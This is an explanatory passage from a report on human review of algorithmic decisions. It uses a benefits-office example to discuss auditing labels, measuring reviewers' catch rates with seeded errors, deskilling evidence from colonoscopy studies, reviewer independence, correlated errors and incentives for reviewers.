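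Asking a second official to judge the 490 overridden cases would take about the same time. If this person is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, they will agree with 180 of the 300 correct overrides and only 4 of the 190 mistaken ones, so 98% of the 184 agreed overrides will be correct. The office can get a third opinion on the other 306 or leave them out of the training data, which would lose 120 correct overrides. Reviewing the overrides again does not find the 200 errors that the first official confirmed. Looking for those would mean rereading all 9,510 confirmed cases, which would take nearly 2,400 hours.

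Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used software to reduce that kind of workload. They examined a set of medical calculations whose answers an older language model had helped produce. Five copies of a newer model recalculated each answer without seeing the original, and a new answer counted if at least four copies agreed on it. Doctors then worked through 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed most, generally without seeing either answer.

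In the most disputed cases, the doctors agreed with 74% of the new answers and 20% of the old ones. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of all the test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the information given. A model trained on the new answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on cases labelled by doctors than one trained on the old answers. The approach saves doctors' time, but it will miss any error that the old and new answers share.

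Errors can be especially hard to spot when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelled medical images and received feedback on some whose answers were already known. When the known images included a balanced mix of positives and negatives, people were less likely to miss rare positives in the rest. Models trained on the labels, after further statistical correction, also detected rare events better. The benefits office could use seeded errors in the same way, but officials who expect more errors may also raise more false alarms.

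Sometimes the office can replace opinions with outcomes. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) recommends having outside experts confirm diagnoses, or following up with patients, before training on the diagnoses. Follow-up takes time, so the model learns from older cases. Follow-up also cannot reveal an outcome that a decision has prevented. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with brain-injured patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would otherwise have recovered. It uses experts' estimates for these patients and evaluates them separately from patients with known outcomes.

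Another way to fill the gap is to make some decisions at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes adding randomness to the alerts that influence which patients get a laboratory test, then weighting the results to represent everyone. If the benefits office investigated a random 1% of the people its algorithm did not flag, each error it found would represent about 100 errors. However, the office would have to investigate people it had no reason to suspect.

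### Fixing errors in race-blind charging software

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested a program called bc2 and followed corrections through to a new version. They had developed bc2, which uses a language model to remove names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race from police reports. California law requires prosecutors to make a first decision about charges after reading a report with this information removed. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

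The researchers collected police reports from across the United States and tested bc2 on 1,067 of them. A more capable language model looked for anything bc2 had missed, and the researchers used a small random sample of human labels to correct for that model's errors. A report failed if it still contained any information that bc2 should have removed, including locations, which the law does not cover.

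The first version failed on 30.0% of reports. Its instructions did not cover abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, or foreign-language text that could suggest someone's ethnicity. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the failure rate fell to 6.7%, or 3.3% counting only the information that the law covers. They did not need to retrain the underlying model, because the failures had been traced to gaps in its instructions.

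The researchers used the same reports to find the problems and to measure the improvement, so, as they acknowledge, bc2 may fail more often on new reports. A fresh set would have given a fairer estimate. Counting users' complaints would probably have been a poorer way to measure failures. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete removal in only 0.698% of the reports bc2 processed. The researchers' test was stricter and used different reports, but busy prosecutors may also miss a stray street name or not bother to report it.

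The study also found that the law's list of details to remove was incomplete. The researchers estimated how well someone could tell which of two reports from the same county involved a non-white suspect, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.821 for the original reports and 0.702 with everything the law lists removed. Also removing locations and more physical details, as bc2 is designed to do, lowered it to 0.627. Prosecutors could have reported every breach of the law without revealing this problem, because leaving those extra details in was not a breach.

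### Approving a new version and going back to the old one

A fixed test set lets an organisation compare every version of the model on the same cases, but the organisation has to keep those cases out of training and pay for reliable labels. Developers may gradually tailor the model to the test, and the cases become dated, so the organisation needs to add new cases while keeping enough old ones for comparison.

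The office should not approve an update on its overall score alone. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that a model can improve on average while introducing new errors for the people and software that rely on it. Suppose a new version reduces wrongful suspensions from 500 to 400, but 150 of the 400 affect people whom the old version treated correctly. The office should review those 150 cases before release, especially if they have something in common. Checking every version this way also delays useful fixes.

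A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to an AI medical device. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

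For example, a plan for software that reads X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed test set. The plan would not cover using the software to look for a different disease. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the EU's AI Act similarly allows changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment. Advance approval saves time, but it offers little protection if the labels in the agreed test are wrong.

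Problems may still appear only after release, so an organisation needs to be able to restore the previous version. It has to keep the old model with its settings and data formats, and decide in advance how large a rise in errors will trigger the switch. It must therefore maintain software it may never use again, and restoring the old version also restores its known faults. The benefits office would also need a record of which version made each decision, to find and recheck everyone whose payments the faulty version had stopped.

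## The skill, information and authority a reviewer needs

Some officials miss a wrongful suspension because nothing in the file shows that it is wrong, while others see the mistake but cannot stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) sort such failures into four kinds. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of review and argue that a reviewer must meet four conditions to be effective.

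### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

- **Causal power:** the reviewer can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer wants to do what the role is for.

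The argument for requiring causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions is that a reviewer who lacks any one of them will let errors through. Suppose an algorithm proposes to suspend payments to a woman in Belfast who flew home through Dublin. An official without causal power finds her payslip and clicks "reject", but the system files the click as a comment and stops her payments. An official without epistemic access can reject the suspension but sees only a risk score. An official without self-control can reject it and has the payslip, but misses it because he hasn't slept. An official without fitting intentions notices the payslip but approves the suspension because his manager counts closed cases. The woman loses her payments in all four cases, but a better explanation of the score could help only the official who saw nothing else.

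On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the result. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, saying that it depends on the setting. An office can therefore use the four conditions to identify what its reviewers lack, but it has to measure the reviewers' performance to find out whether they are good enough.

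### Power to change the outcome

When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades, based partly on each school's past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Teachers' predictions can also be wrong, so this figure is not an error rate, but disadvantaged students were hit disproportionately. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society, whose statisticians might have found the faults, also offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with it only to a limited extent. More expertise in the advisory group would not have changed any grades unless Ofqual had to act on its advice.

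Reviewers can also have formal authority but little practical ability to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also reports that advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive choice, such as stopping a whole production line.

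Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* that if reviewers can override any decision, the people who set the policy no longer control its results. Suppose an agency offers training both to get people into work and to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications. A reviewer who knows only about the first aim could predict everyone's job prospects perfectly and still give the training places to the wrong people. Limiting the number of overrides reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and it also limits how many errors reviewers can correct. Telling reviewers what the system is for seems a better first step.

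### Knowledge of the work and of the algorithm's faults

A reviewer who could not do the task alone has little to check the algorithm's answer against. But competence at the task is not enough. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped radiologists correct wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced failed to correct more than half of them.

Reviewers also need to know where the algorithm tends to fail. For example, an official who knows that travel records omit journeys across the Irish border can look for those journeys. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real examples of the system's failures, and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people detect them later. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that general teaching about AI may not be enough.

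Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exam exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline marks or the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for. A benefits office should decide what its reviewers are responsible for before it trains them, because checking every decision is a different job from looking for a pattern of unfair ones.

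A reviewer needs evidence about the case, even when the algorithm's score comes with an explanation. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. In the benefits office, an explanation might read "absent for 14 weeks", which is clear but would be false for the woman in Belfast. The official needs her payslip and enough time to read it to find the mistake.

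### What forward and backward reviewers each need

| | Forward reviewer | Backward reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Stop or change a decision before it takes effect, and ask for missing evidence | Restore the payment and arrears, reopen similar cases and get the algorithm changed |
| Information | The claimant's current file and a list of the algorithm's known faults | The file as it stood on the day, the software version, the logs and any later evidence |
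| Skill | Quick, sound judgement on many similar cases | Tracing causes, questioning people and telling a pattern from a coincidence |
| Threat to judgement | Long runs of correct proposals | Knowing how the case turned out |

A good caseworker may have everything forward review requires and still be unable to tell from a log why a return flight went missing, while a software engineer who could find the gap might not know whether the claimant was entitled to the money. A small team is therefore better suited to backward review than to forward review, especially when one fault may have affected hundreds of people. An appeal about a single missing payslip needs much less technical knowledge.

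### Whether people lose skill by working with AI

Reviewers who learn to depend on an algorithm may become worse at checking it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it. During the second period, they were using AI in other colonoscopies.

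The study was not a randomised comparison, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients differed somewhat, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead.

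*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportional fall as in the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but there were so few that the study could have missed a large decline.

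A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
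| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. But the AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

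Trainees may benefit from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors.

Short experiments on other tasks have found that people do worse once AI help is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one in which 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI at first. When everyone then worked alone, those who had used AI solved 76% of the problems and the others solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, so part of the gap may reflect less effort rather than less ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where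 people who asked for AI help did worse without it afterwards, though they may have been weaker to begin with.

These studies make it plausible that people do worse on unaided cases while they are getting used to help on others, but evidence of a lasting loss is thin. The Polish arrangement is the closest to that of a benefits office that shows recommendations in some cases and not in others. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied to the Polish study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that it is reasonable for people to practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided they keep the skills they need when the tool fails. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate measurements of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate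 hypotheses, not settle the question.

### Attention when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

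People may miss rare targets more often because they come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner, or because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

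Reading a benefits file for 15 minutes is very different from looking for a letter, so the size of the effect may differ. If the direction is the same, a more accurate algorithm would also make its reviewers less accurate, and the earlier calculation, which kept the catch rate the same after the algorithm improved, would be too optimistic.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed in search experiments, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. An office that makes officials keep each file open for a minimum time may therefore gain little.

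Seeded errors worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and told the students how they had done on those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in the added displays. So in the benefits office, seeding only misspelled names would probably do little to help officials notice missing journeys.

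### Measuring a reviewer

Airports already use seeded errors to measure staff performance. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and immediately notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. In the American version that Becker and colleagues describe, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to retrain.

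A benefits office could do the same with past mistakes that audits and appeals have confirmed, provided the system never acts on the seeded files. An official who reads 500 cases a month might get 20 seeded errors, which would take five hours to review. One month's score would be only a rough estimate of the official's catch rate, because someone who catches 60% of errors on average could easily find anywhere from 8 to 16 of the 20. After five months and 100 seeded errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

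Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures. If 1% of real proposals are wrong, the official sees about 5 real errors a month, and 20 seeded ones raise the share of wrong files to almost 5%. The higher share may keep the official alert, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues.

Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. An official who approves files in 20 seconds each when they take 15 minutes to read has not read them, but a longer review does not prove that the official was paying attention. In Dewis and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to report that there was no target when their minds were wandering. Faster review is not necessarily worse, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an AI agent's work with a new screen design found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully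 more accurate, so confidence is also a poor measure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who use AI agents, found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight.

The override rate combines correct overrides with mistaken ones:

**override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f**

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rate. Suppose three teams each review 10,000 proposals, of which 500 are wrong, and each overrides 490:

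| Team | Errors caught | Correct proposals overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 490 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Choosing at random | 24 | 466 | 942 |

The override rate is more informative once a random audit has estimated how often the algorithm's proposals are wrong. Each override can catch at most one error, so if 5% of proposals are wrong and the team overrides 2%, it catches at most 40% of the errors. If it overrides 8%, at least three of every eight overrides are mistaken.

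With the catch rate on seeded errors, the office can also work out the false override rate. If the ordinary team catches 60% of seeded errors, it presumably caught 300 of the 500 real ones. The other 190 of its 490 overrides would then be mistaken, which is 2% of the 9,500 correct proposals.

This only works if seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the team catches only 40% of real errors, 200 of the 490 overrides were right and 290 were mistaken. Review would then leave 590 errors, more than the 500 the algorithm made, yet the team's override rate and its score on seeded errors would be the same. To tell these cases apart, the office could have a second official reread 950 randomly chosen proposals that the team approved, without seeing the team's decisions. A second official who noticed every error would find about 20 if the team catches 60% of real errors and about 30 if it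 catches 40%. The rereading would take nearly 240 hours, and random variation in the sample could still make the two cases hard to distinguish.

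## Independence and motivation of reviewers

An official reviewing an algorithm's proposal to suspend a benefit may have the claimant's payslip, the skill to read it and the power to stop the suspension, and still approve the proposal. The proposal may have swayed her, she may not want to contradict a colleague, or she may have 30 more files to finish by Friday.

### Three kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of the algorithm's finding, of the person who made or approved the first decision, and of the organisation that gains from the outcome. A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. In a benefits case, for example, an outside judge has no stake in the budget but may read the algorithm's finding before the claimant's evidence. A caseworker who judges the file before seeing the finding still works for the office that saves money when payments stop.

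| Independence from | Forward review | Backward review |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's answer | Often lacking, because the screen shows the proposal first | Lacking in most appeals, but an auditor can work from a file with the answer removed |
| The person who decided first | Usually present, because nobody has decided yet | Lacking if the official who approved the suspension, or a close colleague, hears the appeal |
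| The organisation that gains | Lacking if the reviewers are staff with targets to meet | Lacking if the office investigates itself |

If an office reviews decisions both before and after they take effect, the file on appeal contains the algorithm's proposal and an official's approval. The appeal officer may treat these as two independent pieces of evidence, even if the official only repeated the algorithm's proposal.

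A reviewer's independence from the organisation depends less on when the review happens than on who employs the reviewer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and hiding the algorithm's output from them would not have changed that. Reviewers may face more pressure to favour the organisation after a decision takes effect, because a reversal can oblige it to pay arrears and reopen hundreds of similar cases.

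### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose two officials check every proposal in the benefits office and either of them can stop a suspension. Each misses 40% of the 500 wrong proposals. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which leaves 80 errors. But if neither official thinks of journeys home by land, they will tend to miss the same cases. With a miss rate of *m* and a correlation of ρ between the two officials' misses:

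**share of errors that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)**

A correlation of 0 means that the two officials' misses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. One official alone would miss 200 errors. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28% of the errors, or 140, so the second official has a 70% chance of missing an error that the first missed, instead of 40%. The second official therefore catches 60 of the errors the first missed, instead of 120 if the misses were unrelated.

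The second official also makes new mistakes. If each official wrongly overturns 2% of correct proposals to suspend, and these mistakes are unrelated, two officials block 376 correct proposals, compared with 190 for one. Even if their misses are also unrelated, two officials leave 456 errors in total, compared with 390 for one. The second check is therefore worth having only if the office considers a wrongful suspension at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

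An office might use a second AI model instead of a second person, but models tend to make errors on the same cases. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between any two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with a correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors and 0.41 between a model's and people's. These figures cover all the answers, not just the errors that an earlier check missed, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that a person is a better check on a model than another model is. Prompting a model to think differently may not help much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting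 errors were positively correlated, and that asking models to correct for human errors or take a contrary view did not reliably change this.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often doctors and a language model get the same cases wrong before adopting the model. Doctors and the model diagnose the same cases separately, and evaluators count the cases that only the doctor, only the model, or both got wrong. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation, here about 0.1, can double the number that neither catches.

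Confirming that two sets of errors are unrelated is much harder. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and model with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. A single hospital may never have that many cases with reliable answers.

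A reviewer and a model can also lose their independence once they start working together, as when GPT-4 saw the doctors' answers in Everett and colleagues' trial. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases, in which the model listed all the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

### What reviewers gain by agreeing

An official who earns £5 per case makes £20 an hour by reading each file for 15 minutes, but £900 an hour by approving one every 20 seconds. A production target also rewards rushing if the manager counts closed cases but not missed errors. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* decided for themselves how closely to check AI agents' work, depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they used AI mainly for efficiency,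 partly out of fear of falling behind competitors, and some had sent out AI-written messages without even skimming them.

Blame can influence reviewers as strongly as pay. Suppose a manager checks every override, but a wrongful suspension is discovered only if the claimant appeals and wins, as 8% of wrongly suspended claimants did in the earlier example. If the official gets the same blame for either mistake once it is found, she is safer approving a suspension unless she is about 93% sure that it is wrong. Checking disagreements more often than agreements creates this incentive even if neither the manager nor the official intends it.

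Doctors face a similar imbalance in court. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and whose decision then caused harm. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, experiments in the United States suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for harm if the doctors rejected AI advice. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images. If a radiologist overrides a correct finding, that record is evidence of the mistake.

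Reviewers can also gain from disagreeing with a machine if following it makes them look unskilled. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to worry about their image followed an AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often. When they rejected the advice, which they knew was right 85% of the time, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time.

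### Effort when the algorithm gets better

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses whether a person or an AI system should make the final decision when both can investigate the options. The person is more likely to find out what each option is worth if they put in more effort, but effort is a burden to them. The AI finds out with probability *E*. The person and the organisation may prefer different options. In the model, the person gains 1 from their own favourite and β, which is at most 1, from the organisation's favourite.

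If the AI has the last word, the person's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so effort is worth 1 − E to them. If the person has the last word, their findings always count. Without any findings they would fall back on the AI's recommendation, which is worth Eβ to them on average, so effort is worth 1 − Eβ. In a simple version of the model, the person's effort equals these values. Here is what happens when β is 0.5:

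| AI's chance of finding the answer | Effort if the person has the last word | Effort if the AI has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

People put in less effort when the AI is better, whether they or the AI are in charge, but the reduction is smaller when people are in charge. An organisation may therefore do better to leave authority with people even if the AI would decide better on average. Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than the best available, or with an "antagonistic" one whose recommendations the staff dislike.

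In this model, however, authority motivates people only because they disagree with the organisation. If β is 1, the two kinds of effort are equal and it makes no difference who decides. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey imagines a hiring manager who prefers applicants who look like him. An unbiased AI might motivate him to read every application, but only so that he can argue for his favourites. The model leaves out professional pride and concern for claimants, and Athey and colleagues did not test it on data.

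In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar theory on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematics. He built the applications from a survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew who deserved an interview. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that they knew was right 75% of the time, 85% of the time or always. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and followed the advice more often.

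It is less clear whether the recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions. The group with the weaker AI did significantly better on a measure that accounted for confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) estimates from the original paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. If so, the recruiters with the better AI would have gained about 10 percentage points by always following it. They must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its mistakes. Paying more attention might therefore not have helped on its own, because they could not tell which recommendations to reject.

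Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, so its accuracy may not have caused the difference in effort. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Dell'Acqua does not recommend simply using worse AI. The article suggests other ways to keep people engaged, such as showing them when the system is uncertain about a borderline case.

### Whether reviewers feel responsible

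Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch ten videos of a simulated delivery drone getting into trouble. After each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action to save the drone. The screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest. In the first nine videos, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

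People with one option felt less responsible than those with more, and felt that they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. People with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so even a small choice seems to preserve a sense of responsibility. People could refuse every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), which covers the same experiment, reports that people with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, but were no less motivated.

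The people with one option were also the most accurate, because their only option was the right one. The AI never removed the right answer when another action would have worked, so the experiment cannot show whether people who feel responsible are better at catching an AI's mistakes. If a benefits office let officials choose between "suspend" and "ask for a payslip", the officials might feel more responsible without getting better at spotting errors.

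### Whether the people affected find the process fair

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how human review looks to the people affected by the decisions. They based their research on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out property, then asked 223 others to judge a scenario. In one version, an AI system decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, it flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the output and decided.

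Participants rated the version with a civil servant higher for ability, integrity and benevolence. People who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also found the process fairer. On seven-point scales, each extra point for ability was associated with 0.42 more points for fairness, and each extra point for integrity with 0.63 more. Benevolence was not significantly associated with fairness once the researchers accounted for ability and integrity. Even with a civil servant involved, the average rating for benevolence was below the midpoint of the scale.

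A kinder letter may therefore do less for an office's reputation than a reviewer who seems competent and principled. But the participants read about a civil servant who used her own judgement, and most had not received a warning letter themselves. Yurrita and colleagues note that earlier studies, in which the person mainly supervised the AI, found little or no effect on perceived fairness. An office could also be rated as fair by describing its reviewers well while they approve everything, so measuring perceived fairness cannot replace measuring the catch rate.

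### Remedies and what they cost

**External reviewers** have no colleagues or budget to protect, but they may still favour the office if they depend on it for their next contract. They also know less than insiders. They may not realise, for example, that families in Belfast often fly home through Dublin, and the office controls which records they see. Paying them by the case would bring back the incentive to hurry. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a mathematical model of scientific peer review, predicts that better AI will increase the number of willing reviewers but lower their average effort, because less conscientious people who would once have declined the work can now let AI do it.

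**Rotation** is cheaper. If an appeal goes to a different team from the one that approved the suspension, the appeal officer has less reason to protect the first official. Moving staff regularly also makes teams less likely to start approving everything, but they lose some of the local knowledge that helps them spot missing journeys. Rotation doesn't make reviewers independent of the office itself.

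**Rewards for accuracy** become very expensive as the algorithm improves. An official in the benefits office who approves everything is right 95% of the time. One who reads carefully and catches 60% of the errors is right 98% of the time, assuming she never overrides a correct proposal. A bonus of £1 per correct decision therefore pays her an average of 3p more for reading a file. If she needs £5 to make the effort worthwhile, the bonus has to be about £167 per correct decision, rising to £833 when only 1% of proposals are wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this paradox, which may lead a firm to prefer a less reliable AI or give up on human review. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment based only on the accuracy of the final decisions can avoid it.

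Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors instead. If 4% of files contain one and a careful reviewer catches 60% of them, a bonus of £208 per catch is worth £5 per file on average, however rare real errors become. But they assume that reviewers never override a correct output. In a real office, a reviewer who overrode every output would collect every bonus. The office therefore has to deduct money when reviewers override outputs it knows to be correct. If the deduction equals the bonus, it pays to override only when an error is more likely than not. If the deduction is a third of the bonus, it pays to override when the chance of error is above 25%, which suits an office that considers a wrongful suspension three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

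Paying reviewers for accuracy may also have little effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not improve people's overall accuracy or stop them from relying too much on the AI. Among people working without AI, the bonus did seem to help on questions the AI got wrong, where accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it.

**Protection for dissent** means that an official does not suffer for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. The office could check a random tenth of approvals and a random tenth of overrides, and treat mistakes the same way in both. If those checks were always right, the chance of error above which overriding is safer for the official in the earlier example would fall from 93% to about 37%. The office could still recheck every override before using it to retrain the algorithm, as long as the results didn't count against her.

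Manufacturers can also share the blame. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) use a theoretical model and find that users should bear full liability if they judge an AI's accuracy correctly. If users overestimate it, making the manufacturer share liability can improve the product and, under some conditions, lead users to make more effort.

Publishing reversals lets outsiders notice patterns that the office has missed or would rather not discuss, such as a run of successful appeals from Northern Ireland. But managers who want few reversals may discourage appeals or pressure the people who hear them. If the office also publishes the error rate from random audits by outsiders, a low number of reversals will not hide widespread mistakes.

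## Choosing when to review

A benefits office with able, independent reviewers still has to decide when they should read each case. If they read it before the payment stops, nobody loses money to an error they catch. But every decision then takes longer, including the 95% that are right.

### What the choice depends on

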